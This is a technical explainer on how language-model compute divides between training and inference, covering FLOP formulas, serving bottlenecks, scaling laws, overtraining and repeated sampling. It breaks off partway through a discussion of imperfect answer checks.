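# Shifting compute from training to inference: serving costs, long inputs and the spread of AI models

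## What does it cost to train a model, and what does it cost to run one?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It uses computation at two stages. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers on a large body of text until its predictions are good. During inference, someone runs the finished model to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the same division between a development phase, where training takes the most computation, and a deployment phase, where many copies of the model can run at once.

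Developers can, within limits, shift computation between training and inference. A model with less training can match a better-trained one if it uses more computation on each answer, for instance by generating many attempts and keeping one that passes a test. Extra training can also reduce the computation needed for each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) surveyed several such techniques for the research group Epoch AI in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. Their rule of thumb is that a single technique cuts computation about tenfold at one stage and increases it somewhat more than tenfold at the other. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model will run and who pays for each stage.

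### Counting the arithmetic

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, which each layer multiplies by large tables of numbers. The numbers in those tables are the model's parameters, or weights, and training means finding good values for them. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication.

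Two approximations carry most of the accounting. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

training ≈ 6ND FLOP

inference ≈ 2N FLOP per token

The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A layer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters and needs about twelve operations per token.

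Training uses the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. For each layer, the backward pass computes two sets of derivatives. The derivatives with respect to the parameters determine how far to adjust them, and those with respect to the layer's inputs are used to repeat the calculation for the previous layer. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is about 2N + 2N + 2N, or 6N, operations per training token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this count to study how performance grows with model size, data and computation, and the count is still used.

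GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a convenient example because OpenAI published the figures. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying the product of these two numbers by six gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for training. Running the model takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Villalobos and Atkinson observe that a single inference usually takes roughly the square root of the training compute, with a lot of scatter. For GPT-3 the square root is 5.6 × 10¹¹, within a factor of two of the per-token figure.

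Both formulas ignore the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues show that it is small when the text is much shorter than about twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token). GPT-3 was 12,288 wide and trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, so by their formula the omitted compute is less than 2 per cent. At a few hundred thousand tokens, it can exceed 2N.

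For a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, N in the compute calculation is the number of active parameters. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* describes these as a small fraction of the total. All the parameters still have to be held in memory.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, adds to the compute used in training. The model generates answers, software scores them, and the developer updates the parameters towards answers that scored well. Generating the answers is inference, so part of the compute that developers count as training is inference. For a model with N parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to learn from it. The total is 8N, or 10N if a second, fixed copy of the model also has to process the text for comparison.

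### What happens during one request

Suppose a user sends a document of 8,000 tokens with a question, and the answer runs to 1,000 tokens.

The server first runs all 8,000 input tokens through the model together, in a phase called prefill. In every layer, the attention mechanism computes a key and a value for each token. The key determines how strongly later tokens will match that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. The server keeps both in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

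After that, the server generates one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. This phase is called decoding. The server passes the newest token through all the layers, matches it against the cached keys, mixes the cached values accordingly, adds the token's own key and value to the cache, and selects the next token. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker.

Without the cache, the server would have to process the whole text again for every new token. This request would then take about 8.5 million token passes instead of about 9,000. However, the cache uses memory, which the server's operator has to pay for.

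By the 2N formula, a token takes the same amount of arithmetic in both phases, but its cost differs in practice because a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. For its Rubin chip, NVIDIA gives a peak of 50 petaFLOP per second (5 × 10¹⁶ operations) in 4-bit arithmetic and a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. The parameters of a model of GPT-3's size, stored at 4 bits each, take up about 87 gigabytes. To decode one token for one user, the chip must move all 87 gigabytes, which takes about 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 7 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for well over 99 per cent of the time.

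During prefill, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for every token in the prompt. With a 2,000-token prompt, the same 4 milliseconds of memory traffic support 14 milliseconds of arithmetic. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, while memory traffic usually limits decoding. Real chips fall short of both peak figures, but not by nearly enough to close the gap between the phases.

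The gap between chips' arithmetic speed and their memory bandwidth has also been growing. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's essay, estimates that decoding for a few users takes one or two operations per byte loaded, on chips built for two or three hundred. The essay also reports that from NVIDIA's A100 to Rubin, low-precision arithmetic speed grew at least 56-fold and memory bandwidth 11-fold. Rubin's peak figures imply more than 2,000 operations per byte.

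Measurements confirm that decoding is much slower per token than prefill. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reproduces a test run of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on NVIDIA's B300 chips with 8,000 tokens of input and a single user. The first token arrived after 0.35 seconds, so prefill ran at at least about 23,000 tokens per second. Decoding then ran at 216 tokens per second, roughly a hundred times slower.

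Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means decoding for many users in the same step. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to everybody's newest token. For a model that uses all its parameters, the time for one step is roughly the larger of two quantities:

arithmetic: 2NB / F

memory traffic: (M + BK) / W

Here B is the number of requests in the batch, F the chip's speed in FLOP per second, M the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of one request's cache, and W the memory bandwidth. Each step yields B tokens, so as B grows, each transfer of the weights serves more users. In the Rubin example, about 570 simultaneous requests would be enough to keep the arithmetic units busy if the caches took up no room. But each request needs its own cache, which users with different texts cannot share, and the chip must hold every cache throughout and read it at every step. Long inputs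 therefore reduce the gain from batching.

A chip produces the most tokens when it batches requests from many users, but each user then receives them more slowly, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks efficiency and TCO*. In another run that Morph lists, on the somewhat older B200, 64 simultaneous users each received 40 tokens per second and waited 4.25 seconds for the first. Their combined output was about 2,560 tokens per second, twelve times that of the single-user run, but each user got less than a fifth of the single user's speed. The comparison is rough because the runs used different chips. The same model, at the same 2N, can therefore cost its operator very different amounts per token.

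### Measuring chips by the requests they can serve

FLOP understate the cost of serving, and FLOP per second are also a poor measure of how much serving the world's chips can do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes a replacement, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once on a fixed workload typical of AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, one GB300, a recent NVIDIA chip, is equivalent to eight of the older H200s.

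The lead is much smaller in raw arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts between chips by their 8-bit operations per second, and counts a GB200, a close relative of the GB300, as about two and a half H200s.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold (90 per cent interval 4.2 to 5.1), while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73 per cent of the agent capacity but only half of the 8-bit computing power.

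The workload seems a fair choice. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that long, many-step agent sessions now dominate production traffic, and that more than 95 per cent of the input was already in the cache in the coding sessions they collected for testing. But the index is calculated from specifications and ignores how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If the error is similar across chips, it matters little for judging whether capacity grew 2.6-fold or 4.6-fold, but it matters a great deal for estimating what a token costs.

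The reported gain from the next generation of chips depends heavily on how it is measured. In Epoch's model, the Rubin-based VR200 has about 2.2 times the capacity per chip of the GB300. Koparkar (2026), writing for NVIDIA in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on agent workloads. The NVIDIA figure is a seller's best case and is measured per megawatt rather than per chip, but the change of denominator can hardly explain such a wide gap. Differences in software, workload and the speed promised to each user presumably account for the rest.

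### The cost over a model's lifetime

Training happens once per model and serving goes on for as long as anyone uses it. The lifetime cost is therefore

lifetime cost = training cost + (cost per token × tokens served)

Training a model and running it over its working life takes 6ND + 2NT FLOP in total, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the model processes in use. Inference compute equals training compute when T = 3D, which for GPT-3 is 900 billion tokens. A million people using 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in two and a half years, and a hundred million people would reach it in nine days. This is why Villalobos and Atkinson find that total inference compute over a model's life often far exceeds training compute, even though a single inference takes a negligible amount by comparison. It is also why the best size of model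 to train depends on how much use is expected.

The same formula works in money, but a FLOP costs a different amount in each term. In ordinary training the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process it in large parallel batches, much as in prefill. Decoding leaves more of the chip idle. Applying the training cost per FLOP to the inference term therefore underestimates it, and a careful estimate uses separate costs for input, cached and output tokens. The cost per FLOP also varies within the training term, because in reinforcement learning the model has to decode every answer it learns from.

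The developer pays to train a model before it has any users. Whoever runs the model pays to serve it, and that may not be the developer. A company that downloads published weights, for example, pays for serving but not for training.

The formula omits a third item in developers' budgets, research, which includes trial runs, failed runs and experiments that never become a product. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on computation in 2025, and Epoch AI concludes that most of it went to research and training. Epoch estimates that Claude models sold through cloud partners accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's inference revenue and about 10 per cent of its total computation. If inference computation is proportional to revenue, inference as a whole took roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the total.

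Research and training can take up more of a company's yearly budget than inference, which is consistent with the finding that inference outweighs training over a model's life. The yearly budget covers serving this year's users, research, and training next year's model, which is a much bigger project than the current model if the company is growing several-fold a year. The lifetime comparison counts all of a model's users but only its own training run.

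The balance between training and serving may well have shifted since 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but does not break the spending down by use. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. That would push developers to use more of their chips for serving, unless they chose to turn customers away or raise prices. Published evidence does not yet show which they have done.

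### Per token, per task, per lifetime, and in dollars

"Inference cost" can mean any of four things, and a technique that lowers one of them may raise another.

Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, plus the compute for attention. Compute per token depends on the model's design and the length of the context, but not on the number of users.

Compute per task is compute per token times the number of tokens the task takes. A 1,000-token exchange with a model of GPT-3's size takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Koparkar, citing data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, puts agent workloads at 15 times the tokens of a simple chat request, which would bring the same model to about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP with no change in its compute per token. Tokens reused from a cache would require less compute. Most methods that replace training with work at run time leave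 the model as it is and have it generate more tokens.

A model's lifetime inference compute is the total it uses across all the tasks it is ever given. A method that uses a hundred times as much compute per task can be worthwhile for a laboratory that will run it a thousand times, but far too expensive for a service with a hundred million users.

The price customers pay follows computation only loosely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance on benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year, through the combined effect of economic forces such as competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a later Epoch estimate of 13-fold a year for answering one question from a graduate-level science test with a model that gets at least 81 per cent of the questions right. Neither figure measures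 a fall in FLOP. An operator can cut its price without changing the computation per token, by moving the same model to newer chips, filling its batches better or accepting a thinner margin. A lower price per token also does not guarantee a cheaper task. If the price per token falls tenfold but the customer switches from chat to agents that use fifteen times as many tokens, each request costs 50 per cent more.

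## When does a larger model trained on less data save money?

A larger model trained on less data costs less overall when it will process few tokens over its lifetime. Under heavy use, a smaller model with more training costs less, because its developer pays for the extra training once and saves on every token served. The lifetime total from the previous section is 6ND + 2NT, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens served. Developers use a separate, empirical formula to work out which combinations of N and D give equally good models.

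### The loss formula

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and described their losses with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

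E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and the formula is often called by that name.

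The formula's published constants were wrong because the original fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found this in *Chinchilla Scaling* when they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied that the best use of training compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had only 20, and DeepMind's two other methods also pointed to about 20. The corrected constants, which are consistent with 20, are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

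A model is compute-optimal if its size and data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. With 6ND fixed, a developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger has to train it on 1 per cent less text. The parameter term then falls by about a per cent of itself and the data term rises by about b per cent of itself. The best split is where these two changes cancel:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

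Zhao and Ren (2026) prove in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that only one split satisfies this condition for each budget. For Chinchilla, the two sides of the condition are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so its split is very close to the optimum.

The optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the data and methods used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-analysed and confirmed the original results, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found an optimum of 10 to 12 on two other collections of web text.

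### The curve of equal loss

To compare models of equal quality, fix the loss L and solve the formula for the data that each model size needs:

D = [B / (L − E − A/Nᵃ)]^(1/b)

Plotting training compute, 6ND, against inference compute per token, 2N, for every N gives the curve of equal loss.

The curve is lowest at the compute-optimal size. As the model shrinks below that size, A/Nᵃ takes up more of the permitted loss, so the model needs more text to compensate. Training compute rises, while compute per token falls. Developers call it overtraining when they train a small model on more data than is compute-optimal to make it cheaper to run. Overtraining has a limit, because at some size A/Nᵃ alone equals the permitted loss, and no amount of text is enough.

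A model larger than the compute-optimal size needs less training text to reach the same performance, but the saving is too small to offset the cost of training more parameters on each token. Training and inference both become more expensive, and the developer saves only data.

### A worked example

The four models below all have the same predicted loss as Chinchilla, 1.974, under the corrected constants. The last column gives the number of tokens after which each smaller model has cost less in total than the 70-billion-parameter one.

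| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | FLOP per token served | Cheaper than 70 billion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 0.79 trillion | 6 | 6.6 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | never |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | – |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 trillion tokens |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.35 × 10¹¹ | 24 trillion tokens |

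The 70-billion-parameter model takes about a fifth of the training compute of the 17.5-billion one, but four times the compute per token at inference. The 140-billion model takes 13 per cent more training compute than the 70-billion one and twice the inference compute per token. According to the formula, no model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters can reach this loss.

The break-even volume is the extra training compute divided by the compute saved on each token. For a small model S and a large model L it is

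T = 3 × (N_S × D_S − N_L × D_L) / (N_L − N_S)

The factor of 3 is the ratio of 6 FLOP per parameter in training to 2 in inference. For models with 17.5 and 70 billion parameters, T is about 24 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, would process that many in eight months, while one with a million users would take 65 years.

At 24 trillion tokens, however, the 35-billion model would use the least compute over its lifetime, 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about 3.9 × 10²⁴ for each of the other two. The 17.5-billion model would use less compute than the 35-billion one only after about 66 trillion tokens. The first halving of model size provides most of the saving and raises training compute by just 30 per cent, while the second multiplies training compute by four.

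The calculation assumes that models of equal loss are equally useful and give answers of the same length, that enough training text exists, and that a FLOP costs the same in training and in serving. It also assumes that the developer knows demand in advance. Zhao and Ren show that when demand is uncertain, a developer who cares only about average cost can use the expected number of tokens in the same formula. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of serving 300 trillion tokens and otherwise serves one trillion. The expected volume is about 31 trillion, so the 17.5-billion model is cheaper on average than the 70-billion one, although it will cost more nine times out of ten.

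### How reliable is the 29 trillion?

The direction of the trade is much better established than its size. The 17.5-billion model's small parameter count accounts for 0.132 of the 0.157 by which the loss may exceed E, leaving only 0.025 for the data term. A 1 per cent error in the predicted loss is almost as large as that remainder, and would lower the required text to about 6 trillion tokens or raise it above 2,000 trillion.

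The choice of constants matters just as much. With DeepMind's original, unrounded constants, the 17.5-billion-parameter model would need only 6.7 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla, and the break-even volume would be 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 24 trillion. Those constants make heavy overtraining look far cheaper than the corrected fit does.

The example also goes well beyond the runs used to fit the formula. The 17.5-billion-parameter model has 1,680 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's runs stopped at 341 (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, 2026). *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes DeepMind's data well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further they lie beyond the fitted range.

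The form of the equation may also cause errors, because it adds the parameter and data terms as if they were independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found on two large sets of runs that the errors were largest, up to several per cent, where model size and data were most out of balance. They raised the sum to a fitted power, which cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On DeepMind's measurements, though, the simple sum did about as well. The corrected formula therefore summarizes those runs reasonably well, but it is weak evidence for a precise claim about a model with 1,680 tokens per parameter.

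### Choosing a size for the expected demand

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, were the first to build inference into the scaling formula for any level of demand. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier shown the shift for a single number of inferences. DeepMind had fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise 6ND + 2NT. Differentiating along the curve of equal loss gives the condition for the best size:

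(a × A/Nᵃ) / (b × B/Dᵇ) = 1 + T/(3D)

T/(3D) is lifetime inference compute divided by training compute. If nobody uses the model, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition reduces to the compute-optimal one. As use grows, the best model is smaller and trained on more text. In the worked example, the best size is 35 billion parameters if the model serves about 9 trillion tokens, and 17.5 billion if it serves about 360 trillion. No general formula gives N and D directly, so Sardana and colleagues solved for them numerically.

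Using DeepMind's original constants, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens would save 17 per cent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens, the best choice was to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data, which saved 28 per cent.

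The case for the smaller model is stronger when measured in money than in compute, because generating text leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training and reading prompts use 50 per cent of a chip's peak arithmetic speed and that generating text uses 1 per cent. For a model that matches the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and serves 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal design used only 1.3 per cent more FLOP than the best alternative, but it cost 36 per cent more than the cheapest one. An operator who fills large batches would use more than 1 per cent of peak speed when generating text, so the cost gap depends on how efficiently the operator runs the service.

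Sardana and colleagues also tested whether small models keep improving when trained on this much text. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although only the 150-million-parameter models went beyond 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout, and scores on a broad set of benchmarks closely tracked loss. But the improvement was slower than the usual fits predict. Constants fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of more text, and no version of the formula fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. With the constants they fitted to all their runs, the 17.5-billion-parameter model in the worked example would need very roughly 90 trillion tokens. Their data and architecture were different, so this figure does not replace the example's 29 trillion, but it suggests that heavy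 overtraining could cost more than the example implies.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains why developers should rarely use far more compute on one than on the other. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can cut inference tenfold by training ten times as much. It would then use 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. Overtraining alone cannot reduce inference that much. Epoch AI estimates that it can reduce inference compute per token at most about fivefold, which takes about 16 times the training compute. The corrected formula gives a similar result, with a 14-billion-parameter model needing about 20 times Chinchilla's training compute to match its performance.

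### Several attempts at each question

So far each question gets one answer. If a system makes several attempts instead, a small model can make more of them than a large one for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how that changes the best model to train. They chose the model size N, the training tokens D and the number of attempts k together, under two limits:

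6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget

The inference budget covers one token position across all k attempts. It is separate from the training budget, so the total number of questions does not affect the calculation. A developer with a fixed training budget looks only for the model that will do best with a given amount of compute per question.

Roberts and colleagues modelled performance in two ways. One adds a term G/kᵍ to the loss formula, with G and g fitted to the data, to represent the loss from making only k attempts. Since k equals the inference budget divided by 2N, a larger model gets fewer attempts, which increases this term and favours smaller models. The other predicts the success rate directly. It converts the loss into an average chance of success on one attempt, allows that chance to vary between questions, and calculates how often at least one of k attempts will be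 right. Zhao and Ren give an example of why the variation matters. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, two attempts still solve half. Assuming a 50% chance on every question would give an estimate of three quarters.

They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. Eighty-five came from an earlier study, and Roberts and colleagues trained the other 21 well past the usual ratios. They tested the models on eight sets of simple questions. Four were public benchmarks: LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and the science tests ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA. The other four were synthetic sets of 1,000 questions each, covering factual recall, arithmetic, everyday cause and effect, and spatial relations.

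Both versions gave much smaller and more heavily trained models than the compute-optimal rule at every training budget. To test the forecast, Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas to only the 85 earlier models and predicted the results of the overtrained ones. The loss version was off by 2.8 per cent and the success-rate version by 8.4 per cent, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

They then compared actual models at a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹. That inference budget allows 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters but only one by a model with 901 million. The best overtrained model beat the compute-optimal one on all eight tasks, and on six of them it had 37 million parameters. It scored 49.9 per cent against 27.3 on LAMBADA and 57.9 against 18.4 on arithmetic. On ARC-Easy both scores were close to zero, at 0.14 and 0.07 per cent.

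Developers normally train a model further before release, and overtrained models are harder to adapt. Roberts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all the models on the three science tasks, using two methods. The recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat but stayed far above the compute-optimal ratio, and the overtrained models still scored higher in every comparison. The smallest gap was on SciQ with one of the methods, where the overtrained model scored 66.8 per cent against 57.6.

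The experiment is good evidence that repeated attempts favour smaller models on easy tasks. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in the study. A model of 37 million parameters may complete a short sentence on one of 27 tries, but a small model may be unable to solve a hard programming problem however often it tries. The scores are also calculated from the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer, and they count a question as solved if any attempt would be right, although in practice something has to pick out the right attempt. The cost model also leaves out memory traffic and the KV cache.

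### What developers do, and when they should not

Developers who expect heavy use have a reason to train a smaller model for longer, and the reason is stronger if the model will make several attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning probably strengthens it too, since generating the answers used in training costs less with a smaller model.

Developers have moved strongly toward training smaller models on more data. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected published figures for 257 models. The median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which Zhao and Ren use as an example, had about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

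The gap has also widened over time. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) divided each model's parameter count by the compute-optimal count for its training compute and fitted a trend by publication date. The ratio fell to 0.58 times its previous value each year, halving about every 15 months. For a fixed training budget, a model with 0.58 times the parameters trains on 1.7 times the tokens, so tokens per parameter roughly triple each year. Part of the fall may reflect the spread of mixture-of-experts models, because Ruiloba Portilla counts only their active parameters but compares them with an optimum derived from models that use all their parameters. The trend cannot continue indefinitely at constant quality, since the smallest possible model in the worked example has about 15 per cent of the compute-optimal number of parameters.

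A larger model trained on less data still makes sense in some situations, such as when usage is low. A laboratory that trains a model for a single research project, or a company with a few thousand users, may never serve the 2.5 trillion tokens that would justify even the 35-billion-parameter model.

A cap on training compute, whether from a developer's budget or from law, is another reason to train a larger model on less data. Ruiloba Portilla describes a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, for an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so it would be legal, but the 17.5-billion-parameter model of the same quality would need three times the limit. Such a cap would push developers towards models that cost more to run.

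Scarce data is the only one of these cases that can justify going past the compute-optimal size. The 140-billion model needs 44 per cent less text than the 70-billion one, but takes 13 per cent more training compute and twice the compute per token. A developer can also reuse text. In small-scale tests by Huang and colleagues, four passes over the same data worked as well as one pass over 3.0 to 3.9 times as much fresh data. They also tried making the model 20 to 27 per cent larger with the same text and training compute. This lowered the loss slightly more than their own method of reusing computation, but raised the cost of every decoding step by the same percentage. Ensembles, which combine several models trained on the same text, also use more computation in place of data.

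The formula is a poor guide to how far a larger model can reduce the training data needed. It implies that a large enough model could match Chinchilla's loss with only 190 billion tokens. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a very large model trained on very little text can memorise it, after which its loss on new text rises.

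## How much training can extra computation at run time replace?

A model can often match one trained with ten times as much compute by using ten to a hundred times as much computation on each task. Where software can check answers with little computation, extra computation at run time may make up for a thousandfold or greater difference in training compute, though the evidence for this is limited. Past some point more computation stops helping, and on some tasks it barely helps.

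The previous section varied the size of the model. This section keeps the model fixed and looks at using more compute on each task. The model can search through possible moves, generate many answers and keep one that passes a check, or reason for longer before it answers. These methods all save training compute, but they require the operator to use more inference compute on every new task.

### Tree search in a board game

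The cleanest measurements come from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learns such games by playing against itself. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how a neural network takes in the current position and estimates its value and a probability for each possible move. These estimates guide a search through the tree of future positions, starting with promising moves and continuing to the replies. The program runs the network once for every position, or node, that it adds to the tree, so the compute needed to choose a move is proportional to the number of nodes. With a single node, the program chooses its move from the network's initial output, without searching ahead.

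In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Snapshots for the largest board were then tested with searches of 1 to 512 nodes per move. A network with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well by searching about fifteen times as many nodes. This trade-off held down to searches of a single node.

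The result surprised Jones, because a single search uses so little compute compared with a training run. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended these experiments and found that the rate at which search replaces training depends on how well the program already plays. They measured playing strength in Elo, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings gives their odds of winning. They modelled the rating as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one in the logarithm of training compute and one in the logarithm of the number of nodes searched. Making up for a tenfold difference in training took about 40 times as much search among weak players, while making up for a 40-fold difference took only about 13 times as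 much among strong ones. At perfect play, search could no longer be traded for training, because a larger network also needed more search to reach that level.

### Many attempts and a check

A language model can attempt the same task several times. It normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

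pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A model that succeeds on 20 per cent has about the same chance after nine (1 − 0.8⁹). When the success rate per attempt is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on that rate multiplied by the number of attempts, so a model with a tenth of the success rate needs roughly ten times as many attempts.

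The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in attempts. If the better model had ten times the training compute and the same number of training tokens per parameter, it would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. Its nine attempts would then use as much compute as 28 attempts by the smaller model, assuming equally long answers. The smaller model would make 11 times as many attempts but use only 3.5 times as much inference compute in total. The formula does not give the amount of training needed to get from 2 to 20 per cent, which varies from task to task.

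The formula also applies to one task at a time. Over a mixed set of tasks, the average failure rate falls much more slowly, because after k attempts most of the remaining failures are on tasks with a success rate below about 1/k. If the share of tasks with a success rate below x shrinks in proportion to xᶜ, the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/kᶜ. Making a hundred times as many attempts then cuts failures tenfold if c = 0.5, but only about threefold if c = 0.25.

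Training can change this exponent, according to Levi (2026). *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* analyses a simplified, linear model of learning in which some tasks are inherently harder than others. An undertrained model fails on many tasks that are only moderately hard, which keeps c low. More training raises c until it reaches a limit set by the tasks themselves. The best policy is to put compute into training until c stops rising, then into more attempts. Levi saw the same rise and levelling off in an image-labelling test and in a small language model trained on between 10 and 6,309 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Both differ greatly from a large commercial model. The theory also assumes a perfect check, as do Roberts and colleagues in their joint optimisation of training and sampling.

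### Choosing among the answers

A user wants one answer, so something has to pick the right one out of the k candidates. Software can do this almost perfectly for a program with a full set of tests or a mathematical proof in a formal language, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a medical opinion.

Even a small flaw in the check changes the exchange. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. That answer is right with probability

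p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

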